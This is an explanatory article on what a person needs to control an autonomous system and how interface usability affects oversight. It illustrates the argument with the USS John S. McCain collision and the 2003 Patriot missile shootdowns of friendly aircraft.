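# Human control of autonomous systems: required functions and usable interfaces

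## What a person needs to control an autonomous system, and what usability adds

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Autopilots, driverless cars, missile batteries that pick their own targets and AI agents that write and run code are all autonomous to different degrees. Organisations that use such systems mostly keep a person in charge of them. Under this arrangement, usually called human oversight, the person supervises the system and has the authority to influence its actions or their consequences.

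To oversee an autonomous system, a person needs a way to see what the system is doing and a way to change it. But these functions do no good if the person cannot find them or reaches them too late. People who study the design of displays and controls treat this as a usability problem, and much of the trouble with human control of autonomous systems is of this kind.

All control runs in a loop. A person observes something, understands what it means, decides what to do, acts, and observes the effect, which starts the loop again. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) estimates that a driver parking an ordinary car repeats this loop every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, the car steers and brakes, and the driver only picks the space and starts the manoeuvre. The driver still has a loop, but it is slower and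 idle most of the time. If a group of small children approaches, the driver has to notice them, halt the car, see that it has halted, and let it carry on once they have passed.

Researchers use the term supervisory control for work in which automation performs a task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report by Sheridan and Hennessy, describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Airline pilots and nuclear plant operators do a great deal of it.

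### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet for that slower loop to work, based on the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A simple example shows why the paper includes all four. A robot arm hands parts to a worker on an assembly line, and a supervisor stands nearby with a stop button.

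The supervisor needs causal power, meaning an action that really changes the system or its effects. Without it, she cannot prevent an accident. The formal definition requires "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here means that pressing the button stops the arm. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which are controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button with a broken wire or a veto in a workplace that routinely ignores vetoes. An option that is real but unattractive still counts. For example, the supervisor has the power to halt the whole production line for fun, even though she never will.

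She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about her situation to tell when to act and what to do. A working button does not help if she mistakes a dangerous swing of the arm for part of its normal cycle. She has to know the machine's state, the risks, how she can intervene and what each intervention would lead to, though her knowledge need not be complete. It can be hard to say how much is enough. Suppose an automatically parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could take over, but Herrmann thinks she should also know whether the car cannot recognise such ground or merely has a dirty camera, because a dirty camera will miss other things too.

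Much of epistemic access is what human factors researchers call situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out Mica Endsley's standard account of its three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The supervisor sees the arm move, realises that it has left its usual path, and foresees that it will reach the worker's shoulder in about a second. Epistemic access also includes knowing that there is a button and what pressing it will do.

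Self-control is the ability to keep attention on the task, decide freely and carry the decision out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander. Drugs, lack of sleep or a seizure would have the same result. Even with a perfect view of the arm and a perfect button, a supervisor in such a state would not keep the worker from getting hurt. If a supervisor slams the button by reflex, milliseconds before the arm strikes, Sterz and colleagues count that as a real decision. They concede in a footnote that someone could call it a mere jolt, in which case the definition would need adjusting.

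Finally, the supervisor needs fitting intentions. She has to want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their proper weight. If she cares more about the day's output than about the worker, meeting the other three conditions will not protect him. A supervisor with bad intentions can also do harm. For example, a racist with the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee a university admissions system could deliberately overwrite results that rank people of colour highly, leaving those applicants worse off than they would be without him.

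The paper claims that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four conditions hold. This claim is weaker than it looks, because the definitions of causal power and epistemic access include the word "sufficient", and the paper does not specify how much is enough. It defends this vagueness on the ground that a robot arm and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. That seems right, but somebody still has to find out whether a particular supervisor, at a particular station, knows enough and can act soon enough.

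Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the usual philosophical requirements for moral responsibility, and Sterz and colleagues summarize their view as effectiveness being moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the connection some support. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This suggests that taking away a person's options also weakens their sense of knowing what is happening. Because the finding concerns participants' feelings about the crash, it cannot show that a choice would have made them better overseers.

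### Where other lists agree and differ

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a shorter list, developed for robots that work with people as teammates. It says the partners need observability, predictability and directability from each other. Observability means that each partner makes the relevant parts of its status visible and can interpret the other's signals. Predictability means that each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, through anything from a direct command to a warning, so a robot may also direct a person. Puscas applies these requirements to autonomous weapons in one direction only, with the operator monitoring the weapon, understanding how it behaves and being able to influence it. *Coactive Design* advises designers to provide enough of each property and no more, since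 too much information can be as bad as too little.

In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* takes four conditions for control from systems theory. A controller, which may be a person or software, must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the system, have a model of the system, and be able to find out what state the system is in. Leveson stresses the model because many accidents begin with a controller that acts sensibly on a wrong one. The software of the Mars Polar Lander registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* set sail believing that the doors to the car deck were closed. *Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014), written with nuclear power in mind, gives nearly the same list, but replaces the goal with a "preference relation" that separates wanted outcomes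 from unwanted ones.

| What the loop requires | Sterz and colleagues | Johnson and colleagues | Leveson | Wahlström and Rollenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the system's state | Epistemic access | Observability | Observability condition | Observability |
| Understanding and predicting it | Epistemic access | Predictability | Model condition | System model |
| Aiming at the right outcome | Fitting intentions | No counterpart | Goal condition | Preference relation |
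| Acting so that something changes | Causal power | Directability | Action condition | Controllability |
| Staying attentive and following through | Self-control | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |

The lists all include seeing, understanding and acting, but some of the other matches in the table are only approximate. Predictability is a property of the machine, while a model is something its controller has, so a designer can help either by making the arm move more regularly or by teaching the supervisor how it moves. Having a goal is also a weaker condition than having a fitting intention, since the racist admissions officer meets Leveson's goal condition but lacks a fitting intention.

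The engineering lists do not include self-control because engineers wrote them for controllers in general, including devices that cannot get bored. Boredom is one of the main problems for a person in supervisory control, which is a good reason to prefer the list by Sterz and colleagues when the controller is human. Their list also gives designers more to consider. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped to design oversight interfaces, applies the four conditions to the job as well as the screen. It argues that designers can partly influence even intentions, because satisfying work makes appropriate intentions more likely, although no interface can stop someone with ill will.

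### Whether time is a separate condition

None of these lists includes time, although a person without enough time can obviously lose control. Some newer work does include it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things a reviewer needs: evidence in a usable form, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to alter the result. Without them, approval becomes "largely formal". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person is able to act from whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. It counts time as one factor in feasibility, along with mental effort, cost and urgency.

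Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the conditions they already have. A person with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it in time, and so loses epistemic access. If the option to override lasts only a split second, nobody can use it, so the person loses causal power as well. This works as a matter of definition, because knowledge that arrives after the accident was never sufficient.

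There is still a practical reason to account for time separately, which is that delays add up. Machines contribute some of them. Leveson lists actuators that respond late, processes that take time to change and sensors that report only at intervals, and notes that such lags limit how fast and how far a controller can correct a disturbance. People contribute the rest. For an intervention to succeed,

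*display delay + noticing + understanding and deciding + acting + machine response < time until harm.*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm will hit the worker 1.5 seconds after it leaves its path. The warning light comes on after 0.3 seconds, the supervisor takes 0.6 seconds to notice it, 0.4 to decide and 0.5 to reach the button, and the brake takes 0.3 to stop the arm. The total is 2.1 seconds, which is too late to protect the worker. An inspector who examined the light, the supervisor and the brake separately might still pass all three. It therefore makes sense to keep the four conditions, require that each be met in time, and measure how long the whole loop takes.

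Engineers can also decide first how much time operators should have to respond, then design the system to allow it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen mention the "grace rule" of nuclear engineering, sometimes called the 30-minute rule, which gives operators time to think by requiring the plant to cope for a minimum period without manual action. Operators of a robot arm cannot have half an hour, so its fast protection has to be automatic.

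### Usability and the two gulfs

The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) gives the standard definition of usability: the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach those goals. Efficiency compares the results with the resources used, such as time and effort. Satisfaction is how well the user's responses to the system match their needs and expectations. For the supervisor, the questions would be whether she stops the right machine completely, how much time and effort it takes her, and whether she finds the arrangement acceptable.

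ISO defines usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product. Whether a stop button is usable depends on who presses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings. The same button may work for a day supervisor who watches one robot arm but not for a night supervisor who wears thick gloves and watches six. ISO calls these conditions the context of use, which covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment, including the organisation they work in.

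The interface and the workflow matter most for oversight. The interface is the set of displays and controls through which a person gets information from the system and acts on it. The workflow is the order, number, timing and staffing of the tasks in which the person uses the interface. Reducing the number of arms the night supervisor oversees from six to two changes the workflow but not the interface, and it may help more than a better screen would.

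*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), a classic paper in human-computer interaction, describes two gulfs that an interface can leave between a person's goals and the state of a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the machine accepts. Designers narrow it by making commands match the way the person thinks about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person wants to know. Designers narrow it with output that people can easily perceive, interpret and compare with their goals.

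Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but his only meter shows the current level. He has to read it, wait, read it again and work out the rate in his head. The meter gives him the information he needs, but in the wrong form. A second display shows the rate directly, so he doesn't have to calculate it. Both displays provide observability in Leveson's sense, because the controller can ascertain the state of the system with either one. But the first leaves the operator more work, which he may not do when he is busy.

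The same gulf can lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas reports that an overly complex display made the crew think the plane was descending towards the ship when it was not, and contributed to its identification as a fighter. The crew also trusted the ship's combat system too much, so the display is only part of the explanation.

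Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the gulf of execution with the computer scientist Alan Perlis's warning about a "tar-pit in which everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". A control panel that lets the supervisor set the speed, torque and limits of each joint of the arm may in principle let her do anything, yet require eleven keystrokes for the one thing she wants at that moment. But controls that closely fit a particular set of tasks can make anything outside that set awkward or impossible, which is a concern for oversight because emergencies are often cases the designer did not foresee.

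Practice makes the gulfs harder to detect. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert in the text editor vi who says he only has to think "delete that word" and his fingers type the command. The interface feels direct to him because he has used it for so long, and a new user would have to develop the same skill. A designer who asks only veterans whether a control panel is easy to use will underestimate how hard it is for new users.

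Usability measures how well a person uses the functions an engineer has installed, such as a sensor, a display and a brake. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues define are facts about that person at a particular moment, and they depend partly on this use. Under their definitions, usability is not a fifth condition, because a supervisor who fails to understand the display already lacks epistemic access, which is one of the four.

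### When ease works against oversight

"The operator can stop the machine" can mean several things. It may mean that a stop function exists, so pressing the button would stop the machine. It may mean that the function is easy to use, for example because the button is large, red and within reach. Or it may mean that the supervisor uses the function successfully for oversight, stopping the machine when it is dangerous and letting it run when it is not. A stop function can exist without being easy to use, and ease of use does not guarantee successful oversight. ISO notes that usability covers more than "ease-of-use", and counts the avoidance of harm as a separate outcome.

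Ease of use can even make oversight worse. Suppose the arm now requires the supervisor to approve each unusual movement by clicking a green button. After a few hundred harmless requests, she clicks as soon as the button appears. Hutchins and colleagues point out that people come to perform well-practised actions with little or no conscious attention. That is useful for deleting a word, but the approval request is there to make her consider the movement before she consents to it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself, adds to the problem, and Sterz and colleagues observe that it grows more likely as the system gets more reliable. This is partly rational, because a person with other work to do has little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right.

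The ISO definition largely resolves this paradox because it makes usability relative to a goal. If the goal is to clear the queue of requests, the green button scores well on effectiveness, efficiency and probably satisfaction. If the goal is to catch dangerous movements, it scores badly on effectiveness, and its speed has no value. Problems arise when a designer tests a prompt against the first goal and an organisation relies on it for the second.

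In their review, Sterz and colleagues report that forcing people to take time to think about a case before deciding partly counters their tendency to follow the machine's suggestion, but also makes them less accepting of the system. Another option is to withhold the machine's output until the person has formed their own view. Both methods improve judgement but reduce satisfaction and speed, which makes them very poor choices for a stop button. Herrmann wants people to be able to start, finish, end and sometimes revise an intervention easily, quickly and robustly, which is surely right for halting a robot arm. A sensible design might make stopping easy and approving slower, although if every request had a delay, people would soon wait through it without thinking.

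Simplicity carries a similar risk. Policy documents on autonomous weapons call for "readily understandable" interfaces, and Puscas warns that designers may take this to mean simple ones. Many specialists in cognitive engineering object that a simple screen hides a complicated weapon's complexity from the operator without removing it. She may feel that she understands the weapon until it does something the screen cannot show.

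### Design-mediated failure

A design-mediated failure is a loss of control in which the required function existed but the interface or workflow kept the person from using it. In a hypothetical case, a supervisor watches six robot arms on one screen. A single stop button halts whichever arm is selected, and a thin grey outline marks the selection. When arm 4 leaves its path, an alarm sounds and re-sorts the list of arms, which moves the selection to arm 2. The supervisor understands the warning at once and presses stop, but this halts arm 2. Arm 4 keeps moving for the three seconds she needs to work out what has happened, and injures a worker.

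The sensor, the alarm and the brake all worked. The supervisor was awake, had the authority to act and wanted to prevent the injury. But she did not know which arm the button would stop, so she lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access on this one small point. A separate button for each arm would have helped her, as would a selection that stayed on the arm she had chosen, but an extra sensor would not.

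That suggests testing whether a different interface or workflow would have let the same person keep control with the same underlying functions. If the brake on arm 4 had been broken, no screen layout would have helped, because the function itself would have failed. If the arm moved too fast for anyone to react, the missing function would be automatic protection, however good the screen. If a supervisor saw the danger and chose not to act, the failure would be one of intentions. Tiredness is harder to classify. A supervisor who dozes at the end of a sixteen-hour shift has lost self-control, but somebody scheduled that shift, and scheduling is part of the workflow.

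An investigator could easily miss all this. The log would record that the supervisor pressed stop with arm 2 selected, and the investigator could accurately conclude that the operator stopped the wrong machine. Leveson examined reports on recent aerospace accidents involving software and found that most stopped at a similar point, usually blaming the operators without explaining why they had acted as they did. Similarly, ISO prefers the term "use error" to "human error" because a mismatch between user, interface, task and surroundings can cause the mistake, while the older term presumes the person was at fault.

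## The USS John S. McCain collision: working steering that the crew believed was lost

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned left across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore open the destroyer's side, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. For about three minutes before the collision, the destroyer's crew believed that its steering had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the steering worked and remained available throughout.

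Sailors chose the *McCain*'s course and speed, and a computerised console sent their orders to the rudders and propellers. Because the ship was not autonomous, the accident reveals little about how to supervise a machine that makes its own decisions. But it closely resembles the hypothetical case of the six robot arms, in which a working stop button halted the wrong arm. The sailors had working controls but did not know which of them moved the rudders.

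### Two stations and two steering modes

The Navy had installed the console, part of Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, about a year earlier. One attraction was a smaller crew. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in a ProPublica investigation that the system would let as few as three sailors run a bridge that could previously hold a dozen or more.

The console has two stations side by side, the helm and the lee helm. A sailor at the helm steers with a wheel and can also set the speed on a touch screen. When that is too much for one person, a second sailor at the lee helm takes over the speed. Sailors can also steer from the lee helm. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official inquiry report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five places from which the crew could steer, including an emergency station near the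 stern called aft steering.

With so many stations, the software has to determine which one the rudders follow. In computer-assisted mode, steering moves to another station only after sailors at both stations press a button. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any station can take the steering without the consent of the sailor who has it. Miller and colleagues explain that this lets sailors elsewhere in the ship take over at once if an attack destroys the bridge. It also lets a single sailor take the steering by accident.

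The *McCain* was in backup mode that morning because its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the automation. The system had reported more than 60 major steering faults that month, many of them false alarms, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. After another false alarm at about 4:35, Sanchez ordered the switch to backup mode. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the official reports, notes that the Navy's written guidance treated computer-assisted mode as normal. But Sanchez believed that backup mode gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and other captains had told him they preferred it too.

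His choice was reasonable given what he knew. He had seen the automation malfunction for months, and the manual on board was three years out of date. But the mode he trusted more lacked the two-person check on transfers of control.

### From the captain's order to the collision

At about 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and manage the speed at the same time. The helmsman had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship by himself only six times. Sanchez ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau considers this a normal order in heavy traffic, but nobody had planned for it, and the crew had seldom practised it. The timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* lists the main events that followed.

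| Time | Event | Station with the steering |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering passes to the lee helm and the rudders centre | Lee helm |
| About 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering | Lee helm |
| 05:22:07 | An order to slow down reaches only the port (left) propeller shaft | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes control back | Helm |
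| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the two shafts | Helm |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker strikes the destroyer | Aft steering |

Nobody has established exactly how the steering moved to the lee helm. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate supervising them each denied touching a control that could have moved it. The system's logs contained no sign of a malfunction, and the NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering unintentionally.

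The helmsman had been holding the rudders one to four degrees to the right to counter a current. When they centred, the ship began to drift left. He turned the wheel, got no response and called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

Separated throttles made the turn worse. The ship has two propeller shafts, and the console normally "gangs" their throttles, so moving one moves both. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, transferring the throttles to another station separated them, and the sailor who received them had to gang them again by hand. The boatswain's mate had transferred only the port throttle when the report of lost steering distracted him. The starboard throttle followed more than a minute later. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that gangs them, but the logs show that they stayed separate.

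When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the port shaft, to 44 revolutions per minute, while the starboard shaft stayed at 87. With more thrust on its right side, the ship was soon turning left about twice as fast as before.

Meanwhile the crew tried to restore steering that was still working. They switched to spare steering units and sent sailors to aft steering, where the first arrived nearly a minute after the helmsman's report. When aft steering took control for the second time, its console still held an order for 33 degrees of left rudder, and the rudders briefly swung that way. The sailors there then steered right and had almost stopped the turn 14 seconds before the tanker hit.

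### What the crew could see

The screens at the helm and lee helm both showed which station had steering control. According to Soule's *HRO 9j Collision at Sea*, each would have shown the lee helm in control, but none of the three sailors working there reported noticing it. Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text, slightly larger than 12-point type. As The Diplomat (2017) points out, the lee helm was an arm's length from the wheel, yet nobody on the bridge thought to check whether the helmsman could take the steering back.

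Sanchez saw an indicator that correctly showed the rudders at zero degrees while the ship swung left, which suggested that something other than the rudders was turning the ship. Displays of the shafts' speeds were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, but someone had to compare the two speeds and infer a turn from the difference, at a moment when everyone was thinking about the rudders. This is the gulf of evaluation that Hutchins and colleagues illustrate with their water tank example, though the crew had far less time to do the arithmetic.

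The second-in-command came closest to noticing the mismatch between the shafts. At 5:22:45 he saw that the ship was slowing less than it should and told Sanchez, who ordered 5 knots. The order was a sensible response to an accurate observation, but it widened the mismatch. The Navy's timeline shows the port shaft then slowing further while the starboard shaft still turned at 87 revolutions per minute.

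Months of false alarms had also made a steering failure the obvious explanation. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

The helm also had a large red override button, which transferred steering to the station where someone pressed it. Pressing it was the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reprints the NTSB's finding that pressing the button when the steering seemed to fail would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

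The helmsman did not press it because he, like many of his shipmates, thought it would send the steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, told investigators that she skipped this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. She had good reason to, since the captain had ordered that mode 45 minutes before. But Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that transferring the steering to the lee helm had also switched it to computer-assisted mode.

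Professional Mariner reports that nobody on the bridge pressed the button. In a more detailed account by Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge pressed it after aft steering had taken over, hoping to send control to the stern. Instead, the button returned steering to the helm, as it was designed to do, more than two and a half minutes after the helmsman had lost it.

### Which conditions held

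The crew had causal power throughout, which is one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. The helmsman's wheel had become a pseudo-option, but the button at his station was a real option, and the lee helmsman could have steered the ship if he had known that his station had the steering.

In principle, the bridge gave the crew epistemic access through an indicator for the station in control, displays for both shafts and a written emergency procedure. But the crew was wrong about which station had the steering, which mode it was in, whether the throttles were ganged and what the red button did. The crew could probably have avoided the collision if it had known either which station had the steering or what the button did.

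Self-control is harder to judge. Fourteen people were awake and on duty on the bridge, but they had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. The NTSB found that fatigue impaired their awareness and response, but no one knows how much better a rested crew would have done. To give his sailors more sleep, Sanchez scheduled the larger and more specialised team that the Navy uses for narrow channels for 6:00, against the advice of three senior officers, which left a less skilled team on the bridge until then. The Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely if he had called up the specialised team well before entering the strait.

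The sailors all wanted the ship to arrive safely. The Navy accused them of complacency, which is a failure of care, but nobody has suggested that they had bad intentions.

The crew had 199 seconds between the transfer and the collision. That was more than enough time to press a button and for the destroyer to turn, but they spent nearly all of it trying to find out what was wrong.

### Design or training

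The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It lists three contributing causes: the crew's loss of situation awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedures, and the use of backup manual mode. The board did not list the console's design as a cause, but it found separately that the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

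The Navy put more of the blame on the crew. Its report, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), attributes the accident primarily to complacency, over-confidence and a lack of procedural compliance. Prosecutors dropped a homicide charge against Sanchez, who pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the console, who had received at most an hour of instruction on it, pleaded guilty to the same offense. Miller and colleagues argue that the Navy punished sailors for failing to master a flawed system that the Navy itself did not fully understand.

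There is a strong case that training was the main cause. Destroyers had sailed with versions of this system for about six years without a major accident. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come on loan from a cruiser without the system. Soule reports that the ship's qualification standard did not require sailors to show that they could transfer control between stations. The written procedures did not explain how to move the steering from one bridge station to another or how to gang the throttles, and they included no warning that some actions separated the throttles. A crew that had practised the transfer and knew what the red button did would probably have recovered in seconds.

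But the design made much of what the crew needed to learn difficult. The console let one station take the steering without the other's agreement and identified the new controller in small type. It also separated the throttles during a routine transfer. The senior officer responsible for the ship's training standards did not understand how to transfer steering either, which suggests that the problem went well beyond a few careless juniors. A later Navy review, which Miller and colleagues quote, acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. It also criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering the effect on operators.

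The console's design was probably a cause of the collision, since a clearer console could have let the same crew keep control. An alarm and a large display reading "steering at lee helm" would have shown the helmsman where steering control was, which he did not know, and throttles that stayed ganged would have slowed both shafts. Better training would probably have prevented the collision too, so identifying one cause does not rule out the other. But a clearer console also helps a sailor who is new or has not slept, so the NTSB's statement of probable cause gives design too little weight. A single accident cannot settle how much weight design should get, and trials with comparable crews on different consoles would be better evidence.

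### Confusion over who has control

Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four more cases in which sailors lost control of a ship's heading, or thought they had, although no steering hardware had failed. In three of them, someone was wrong about which station or mode was in control, or took control without the bridge knowing.

In one case, aft steering still had control after checks the previous day. When the bridge reported a loss of steering, the sailor at the stern operated the switches to take control but instead handed it back to the bridge. The crew took up to 20 minutes to find and correct the error. In another, a civilian mariner mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm and took the steering while another ship was alongside. In the third, a relief helmsman assumed that the ship was on autopilot when it was in hand steering, and the ship wandered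 about 40 degrees off course towards a tug and its tow.

The notice does not identify the consoles, so these cases are not evidence against touch screens in particular. It mainly advises sailors to know their equipment. But it also reports that Navy ships use more than 20 different control consoles, and that an expert on one may be a beginner on another, even within the same class of ship. If the fleet used fewer kinds of console, sailors would have less to relearn.

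The same confusion can occur in autonomous systems, where control passes between a person and software instead of between two sailors. In both cases, the person needs to see at a glance who or what is in control, and an accidental touch should not transfer it. A transfer should also preserve settings such as the ganged throttles, or warn the person receiving control that the settings have changed. The accident is less useful for understanding the effects of long, uneventful monitoring, because the *McCain*'s helmsmen were busy the whole time.

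### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to mechanical controls on its destroyers. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reports that the NTSB had given a reason for this change, noting that operators can miss important feedback when they cannot feel a mechanical control move or see its position. If the lee helmsman had pulled back one of two levers, he could easily have seen and felt the gap between them, but on the touch screen he had to notice the positions of two sliders.

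The mismatched throttles were more than a minor factor in the collision. The NTSB found that they sped up the turn and named them as one of three things that together brought the destroyer into the tanker's path. *U.S. Navy destroyers without physical throttles?*, on the marine electronics site Panbo, argues that touch-screen throttles were not a major factor, and points to the NTSB's emphasis on oversight, training and procedures. This is partly right, since levers would not have stopped the steering from moving to the lee helm.

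Physical controls are not enough by themselves, however. The helmsman's wheel still turned normally after the software had stopped passing its movements to the rudders, so its feel and position gave him no clue that steering control had moved to the lee helm. A mechanical control provides reliable feedback only while it is connected to the machine, and on a ship with several stations the operator needs to know when a control is disconnected.

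Marketplace's *For U.S. Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019) reported that the throttles would return on some ships. According to Miller and colleagues, the plan was to install physical throttles and simplified touch screens on new destroyers and on 32 existing ships over seven years. Northrop Grumman, which developed the original system, was chosen to install the improved one.

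The Navy made other changes sooner. It instructed destroyer captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had been trying to do. It later required captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls. The NTSB recommended keeping the steering in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which would preserve the two-person check. To reduce fatigue, the Navy now requires surface ships to use watch schedules that let sailors sleep at about the same time each day, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The *McCain* returned to operations in June 2020, nearly three years after the collision.

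## Patriot missile crews in 2003: displays were checked, supervision was not

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects, classifies and destroys incoming missiles and aircraft. Unlike the *McCain*'s helmsmen, who were steering by hand, Patriot crews mostly supervised software that performed these tasks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American batteries made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

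After the shootdowns, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of the crews' performance. He found that Army specialists had spent about 20 years assessing the crews' controls and displays but had paid little attention to whether anyone could supervise the weapon.

### From firing the weapon to supervising it

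*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode they have few other chances to influence an engagement.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the 1970s designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where software can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

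In the 1991 Gulf War, crews began using Patriot against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. The system seemed to do well, and the Army came to rely on its automatic mode despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley argued against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper, without success.

### The two shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the object to identify itself as friendly, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

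The symbol was easy to read but wrong. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply. The cockpit did not display the fault, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft that could not identify themselves.

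The Patriot crew had few other ways to identify the object. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. Neither account defines its interval, so the two figures may start from different moments. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but with ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the symbol. The ministry's investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had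 been trained to fire early and trust the system.

After this accident, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second check before each launch. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on a Patriot radar, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

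Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the radar had reported one, and its seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Officers on the *McCain* were similarly mistaken about their ship's steering mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this recommendation reflected hindsight bias, and that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

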